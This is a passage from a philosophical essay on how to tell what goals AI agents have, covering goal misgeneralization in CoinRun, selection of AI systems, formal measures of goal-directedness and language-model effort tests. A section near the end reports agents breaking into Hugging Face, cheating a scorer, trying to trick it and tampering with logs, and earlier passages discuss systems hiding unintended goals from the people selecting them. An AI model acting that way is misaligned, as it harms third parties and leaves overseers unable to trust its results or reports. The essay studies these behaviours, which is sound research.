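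A little variety in training helps agents learn to pursue the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was aiming for the wall. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to the moment just before the wall, and its estimates didn't clearly differ when a coin was in view. The part that chooses moves kept sending the agent right regardless. The two parts of the network, though trained on the same reward, had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

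In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so the agent needed every key to earn the most reward. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it could use only half of them.

### Fodor's frogs and the coin

In Fodor's pond, the flies and the specks were the same things. The training levels pose a problem of the same form, though this comparison is an inference, since Langosco and colleagues don't mention Fodor. The coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that goes for coins and one that goes to the end would have earned exactly the same rewards. We therefore can't tell from the rewards which one training produced.

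Moving the coin separates the two features and makes it easy to see which one guides the agent. We can also tell which feature the reward depended on, because the game rewards getting the coin wherever it is and gives no reward for reaching the end. We can establish both facts without appealing to a law about coins or to what the trainer had in mind, because the game's program determines what earned the reward and the network's parameters determine what the agent does when the coin moves.

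However, the two answers differ, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to read goals from training. Running right brought the agent to the coin, and the coin brought the reward, so training favoured both, much as selection favoured every effect of the antelopes' haemoglobin. If we identify the goal by what finally brought the benefit, as Millikan does with the frog's food, the agent is after the coin and keeps making mistakes. It also seems to be making mistakes if its goal is greater reward, as Butlin's account suggests. If we identify the goal by what the agent responds to, as Neander does with the frog's eyes, it is trying to go right and succeeding, and only this description predicts its next run.

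Even when the reward distinguishes between two goals, it may not show which one an agent has learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, in a place with no other way to light it. The reward arrives when the lamp lights, so its timing shows that it is for the light and not for pressing the button. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons would both press as often as they could, so training based only on behavior would not favor either one.

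Sometimes the result depends on the learner's own tendencies. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials (excluding those in which the red line blocked the way), although its training had never rewarded colour over shape. Predicting the choice would have required knowing something about how such networks learn, just as predicting white patches would have required knowing about fox genetics.

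### Language models and their many breeders

These experiments are several years old and used small game-playing networks, so they show that goal misgeneralization happens, but not how often it happens in the language models of 2026. It is also much harder to list everything that coincided with a high score in those models' training. In the coin experiment, there was one obvious alternative goal, whereas an answer that people rate highly may be true, flattering, confident and long all at once.

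The recent dispute about selection and AI concerns a broader process than training, in which companies and users decide which models to keep. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between AI developers amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that this competition meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows, since people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient instead. They admit that a domesticated system need not be safe, because people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

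In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without such control. In announcing the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Müller and colleagues think comparing AI to domestic animals is too reassuring. Anyone can copy and modify an openly available model, so many different people are doing the selecting. Developers also select for cognitive ability, rather than for things like the taste of milk as farmers do, and this may affect whether people can stay in control.

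In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, since thousands of people, often choosing unconsciously, produced the old varieties of crops and dogs. This is true but less reassuring than he intends, because unconscious selection also led farmers to enlarge the seeds of potatoes they grew only for the tubers. Many people each choosing the model they like best might similarly produce something none of them wanted.

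One system they discuss, the Darwin Gödel Machine, does maintain a population of programming agents. It picks one from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result on coding problems. Boudry counts this as breeding because people chose the tests. That seems right, but the tests determine only what gets rewarded. As in the coin example, the agents might learn to pursue something else that correlates with passing.

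Müller and colleagues also say that current models already show some competence at deception, but Boudry thinks it is too early to say so. Language models learn from human writing, so they will produce deceptive text when a story calls for it, and companies retrain models that behave badly. But retraining can only discourage the behaviour that testers notice. Boudry and Friederich consider whether a system might hide its aims from the people selecting it. They object that using this possibility to argue that selection will produce selfishness threatens to be circular, since the system must already be selfish to want to deceive those people. This objection works against the evolutionary argument, but it doesn't rule out that a system could acquire an unintended goal by a coincidence in training, as the CoinRun agent did, and later have a reason to conceal it.

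### What the trainer meant

The CoinRun agent's trainers meant it to collect coins, but it ran to the right. A trainer's intention therefore influences a model's goal by guiding the choice of rewards and training levels, but doesn't determine it, just as Belyaev's aims didn't determine the colour of his foxes. After training, the network's behaviour depends on its parameters and surroundings.

The designers' intention does determine whether we should call the result a failure. Langosco and colleagues say that going for the yellow gem is goal misgeneralization *if* the agent was supposed to collect lines. If they had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same choices by the same network would have been a success. Whether Dennett's drinks machine made a mistake depended on its owners' wishes in the same way.

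A trainer who discovers the wrong goal can do more about it than a breeder can, because she can change a few levels and train again. She may not even need to supply new rewards. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in levels with moved coins, without being told what earned a reward there. It turned back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. But someone first has to think of moving the coin. Langosco and colleagues could tell whether their agent was running to the wall or just to the right only because they also thought to let it run through the wall.

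## Reading an artificial agent's goals from its behaviour

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, they learned something about their agent's goal that they could not have learned from its training rewards. Dennett's intentional stance would let us go further and ignore the training altogether. His test is that assuming a goal must predict behaviour better than the alternatives do. Several researchers have turned this test into definitions precise enough to calculate with, though they disagree about what the alternatives are.

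### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device description lists how the system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever serves it best. Each kind of description gives some probability to the behaviour we observe. Let A be that probability averaged over the possible agents, and D the same for the possible devices. If we begin undecided between the two, Bayes' rule gives

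P(agent) = A / (A + D).

A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that picked moves for the Go program AlphaGo could only react to the board in front of it, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its parameters.

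Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their test, a device's next move depends on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. An agent heads for a balloon and sometimes makes mistakes. The figures below are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a lower figure means a better description.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
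|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference makes the agent description over 900 times as probable as the device description. The method also works when the agent moves clumsily, as on the 66-step path. It works when the agent changes its mind only if the agent descriptions allow for such changes. If they don't, the agent figure for the triangle that switched balloons rises to 92.1, and the device description becomes the more probable one.

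The triangle had no goals, because the experimenters could make it follow whatever path they liked. The method correctly shows that somebody or something was steering towards a balloon, but it doesn't show whether that was the triangle. The result also depends on which descriptions we allow. If a fifth balloon were left off the list of possible goals, a triangle that went straight to it might look like a device.

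### How strongly does a mouse seek cheese?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. They compare predictions that assume a goal with predictions that assume random behaviour.

They imagine a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese on the left or the right. The mouse sees the cheese and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To predict this from a goal, we give cheese a value of 1 and no cheese a value of −1, and assume that the mouse picks the better option with probability

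e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

The number β says how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it almost never makes a mistake. We choose the β that predicts the real mouse best, which here is ln 2, because that gives exactly 80%. The average logarithm of the probability we gave to what the mouse did is then

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing would give ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that ignored the cheese would score 0.

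A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Without that change, a high score means that the cheese affects what the mouse does, and we have to check separately whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

A system scores lower for an easy goal, since it can achieve one by accident. In another grid, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four, and the score of the best possible strategy for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9. When an algorithm searched for whatever goal best predicted the behaviour, widening the target hardly changed the score. The strategy always headed for the nearest target squares, so the goal of reaching those squares predicted its path better than the goal the researchers had designed it for.

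### A mouse on ice

Both methods use only what a system actually does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that we should ask what a system *would* do, and defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but nobody thinks it is trying to, and it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

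Their mouse also has cheese on one side or the other, but it can't see where, and it stands on ice. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

so going right is the better choice. Now suppose we make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. Trying to go right now succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has had enough trials to discover this will try to go left. It will also change direction if we leave the ice alone and usually put the cheese on the left.

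A further experiment can separate ends from means. If we give the mouse its cheese at random, regardless of where it goes, it should stop caring how slippery the ice is. That would show that it wanted to be in the right-hand square only to get the cheese.

By this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. Similarly, they don't count most trained game-playing programs as agents, because the programs' parameters no longer change, but they do count the training process.

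The three methods therefore give different results for the thermostat. It is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues and fails Kenton's test, but it should get the highest possible score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if it always switches the heater correctly. I don't think this means one of the methods is wrong, because the thermostat reliably produces a result but can't find another way to produce it.

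MacDermott and colleagues fairly criticise Kenton's test for requiring us to label some features of a situation, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as background rules. They show that the same mouse counts as an agent if our model includes such rules as separate variables, but not if it leaves them out. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer.

### Peahens, peacocks and natural selection

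To apply Kenton's test to evolution, we first have to decide what counts as the system. A single peacock fails the test for the length of his train, because his train would be just as long if peahens began to dislike long ones.

A population that evolves over many generations does better on the test. In the fox example, tails lengthen because long ones help the birds escape. If long tails made the birds easier to hold, tails would shorten. If tail length no longer affected how many sons a male left, the population would stop responding to changes in how the fox hunts, just as the mouse would stop responding to the ice. The test therefore identifies an agent whose "choice" is a tail length and whose "goal" is offspring.

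Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds all and only the real agents, but the proof assumes that only an agent's choices respond to consequences in this way. They say that without such assumptions the procedure may produce false positives. Our question is whether an evolving population is an agent or a false positive, so we can't use this proof to decide it.

The proof also assumes that agents make the best choice in every situation, which populations don't. In the earlier example, organisms could reach a fitness of 1.1 only by passing through 0.95. If the final combination had a fitness of 0.8 instead, a planner would drop her plan, but selection would remove the intermediate forms just as before, because a population responds only to the consequences of variants it already contains.

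An experimenter could apply the test to a peahen by showing her two males behind two doors and letting her learn that each door leads to the male behind it. The experimenter would then switch the passages so that each door leads to the other male. A simple clockwork peahen that walks towards the longest tail in view would keep going through the wrong door, like the thermostat with the rewired heater. If a real peahen learned to use the other door, she would pass the test with respect to reaching that male. The experiment could therefore distinguish the two birds even if they had the same effects on later peacocks. Passing wouldn't prove that the real peahen feels anything, since someone could build a clockwork peahen that learns.

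The peahen might still fail the test for having healthy chicks as a goal. If males with fine trains began to father sickly young, and she kept choosing them however many broods she lost, her choice would not be aimed at healthy chicks. But over many generations, the preference might disappear from the population. So the peahen can pass the test for one goal, and her lineage can pass it, in the weaker sense, for another.

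A theorem of MacDermott and colleagues supports this separation. Suppose we score a peahen's possible goals only by how well they predict her choices. Suppose also that once we know which male she mated with, her choice gives us no further information about how many grandchildren she will have. Then some goal involving the male must score at least as high as the more distant evolutionary goal of having grandchildren.

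### Do language models try?

A student who fails an exam may have lacked ability or effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

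In an invented example, random stacking produces towers of 15 cm on average, and a model whose abilities would allow 18 cm builds towers of 17 cm. The model scores two thirds. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

The tasks involved three to five imaginary blocks. In one, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues also had the model separately estimate the height of a single block, and used its errors to simulate how well it would have done on the tower if it had measured just as carefully. In other tasks, a model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build those towers while some of its actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it.

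Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others when it also had to work out the arrangement, so it scored lower on goal-directedness.

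Everitt and colleagues tested whether the Gemini models were simply losing track in long conversations by leading them through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation.

The more serious limitation is that the score measures effort only towards the goal in the instructions. Developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that measures each block once may be doing that very well. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare it to an animal that also has to save energy. A peahen that inspects three males instead of thirty may want a good mate as much as any other hen, but also want to eat.

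These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and block towers are a narrow test, so the ranking matters less than the method. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds to that method by describing how a language-model agent responded to changes in its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, but it was sensitive to goal-like things that were irrelevant to its task. The paper also uses probes to test whether information about the goal can be read off the network's internal activity before and after it reasons. Probes are a way to look for the inner representation of the goal that Okasha wanted. But a network may contain information that it never uses, so after a successful probe, researchers would still need to alter the information and observe what the agent does.

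### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported that the agents did it to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded instead that the agents broke in to understand how the program that scored their answers worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

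Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. This behaviour fits an interest in the scorer better than an interest in the solutions, since a correct solution presumably needs no trick to be accepted.

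The investigators also read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In a post reproduced by The Code, one investigator says the team came to understand this reasoning fairly well in aggregate on some important topics, including whether the agents knew that their behaviour was unwanted. The agents disagreed about that behaviour. *Brief independent investigation* quotes one that refused to take part because it judged another agent's activity to be malicious. The agent that refused thought the other might be after hidden records, so it was also inferring a motive from behaviour.

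An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but like a breeder's account of what he selects for, it may be mistaken or insincere. noze adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and a fake transcript may reveal nothing about why an agent acted. Patterns across many transcripts are therefore safer evidence than any single one.

A reader of the investigator's essay from Planned Obsolescence proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and influencing the evaluator was a useful way to do that. This is compatible with METR's conclusion, because an agent that wants a high score has a reason to find out how the scorer works, just as the mouse that wants cheese has a reason to care about the ice.

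One could use Kenton's test to separate these motives. Suppose OpenAI ran copies of the agents in a sealed simulation and gave them the scorer's code at the start. If the original agents attacked to understand the scorer, the copies should have no reason to attack, but if they wanted the solutions, the copies should attack anyway. OpenAI could also convince the copies that nobody would use the scores, to test whether the scorer mattered to them only as a means of doing well. If they still investigated it, their behaviour would be harder to explain as mere eagerness to do well.

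### Many goals for the same behaviour

We can describe any system as wanting to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the highest score for pursuing a goal if its own actions count as the goal. They therefore think that measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would tell us little.

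They respond by looking for goals only in the effects of the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. One could also penalise complicated goals. Both methods rule out the trivial answer but can still leave more than one candidate goal. During training, "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well, and neither is very complicated. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying how behaviour responds to interventions, as Kenton's test does, might distinguish real goals from ones that merely coincide with them.

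That reply is right, but it leaves some uncertainty. If two goals would lead an agent to act identically in every situation we could put it in, we can use either one to predict it. The uncertainty comes from goals that would produce the same behaviour in every situation we have tried but different behaviour in others.

### Playing a part

A language model can write convincingly as a pirate who wants gold, and nobody concludes that the model wants gold. So perhaps all its apparent goals belong to characters it is playing.

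The comparison with an actor helps up to a point. We can tell that an actor playing a poisoner doesn't want to poison his colleague because his behaviour outside the play doesn't fit that goal. We can check a model in the same way, by changing the prompt and seeing which patterns remain. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", or that its answer didn't matter. It built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. How hard a model tries therefore seems to depend partly on the model, and not just on the role the prompt assigns to it.

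The comparison fails when the character can act on the world. If a model plays a hacker and has access to a real network, it breaks into real computers. To predict what it will do while the role lasts, we need to know the hacker's goals. The objection does show that we should attribute those goals to the model only in that role, and expect them to vanish if the role changes unless we have evidence that they persist.

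### Choice in organisms and machines

Denis and Raymond Noble claim that artificial systems lack the kind of choice that organisms have. They define a goal as the situation towards which an agent's action leads, and a chess computer's moves lead towards checkmate, so this definition alone can't support their claim. They would also have to say that the computer isn't an agent, or that it has a goal without having chosen anything.

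One difference between organisms and artificial agents might be that an organism has to keep itself alive, so it has something to lose, whereas a chess computer goes on running whether it wins or loses. The immune-system example suggests another possible difference, that organisms can use chance to solve problems they have never met. This is less convincing because many learning programs also try random moves to find out what works.

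That difference is important and may be part of what we mean when we say that something matters *to* an animal, but we can still predict the computer's next move just as well from the goal of winning. The Nobles could be right about choice even if the formal tests correctly identify goals. If the Nobles mean that no machine could ever have something to lose, they need a further argument, because people could build a machine that had to find its own power and repair itself.

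### From goals to moral status

Passing these tests for having a goal does not imply that a system is conscious or has moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake. The tests assess how well a goal predicts behaviour, or whether behaviour would change if its effects did, and a system could pass them without feeling anything. A thermostat passes one of them, and an evolving population arguably passes another.

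If it is bad for any agent to have its goals frustrated, even if the agent isn't conscious, then we would wrong a population of moths by protecting it from birds if that stopped it from evolving better camouflage. Anyone who applies this principle to language models but not to populations has to say what else a goal needs before its frustration matters.

If feeling is what is missing, better tests of goal-directedness won't detect it, and neither will Jablonka and Ginsburg's marker for consciousness, which they apply only to living organisms. What is missing might instead be a richer kind of desire, such as one that an agent can weigh against its other desires and revise when it learns more. An experimenter could look for that in a language model's behaviour, much as one could in the behaviour of a frog that has had longer to listen.

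A lack of goal-directedness also doesn't show that a system feels nothing. If Everitt and colleagues asked a person to measure imaginary blocks all afternoon, that person would probably get a low score too, and the reason might be boredom, which is a feeling.
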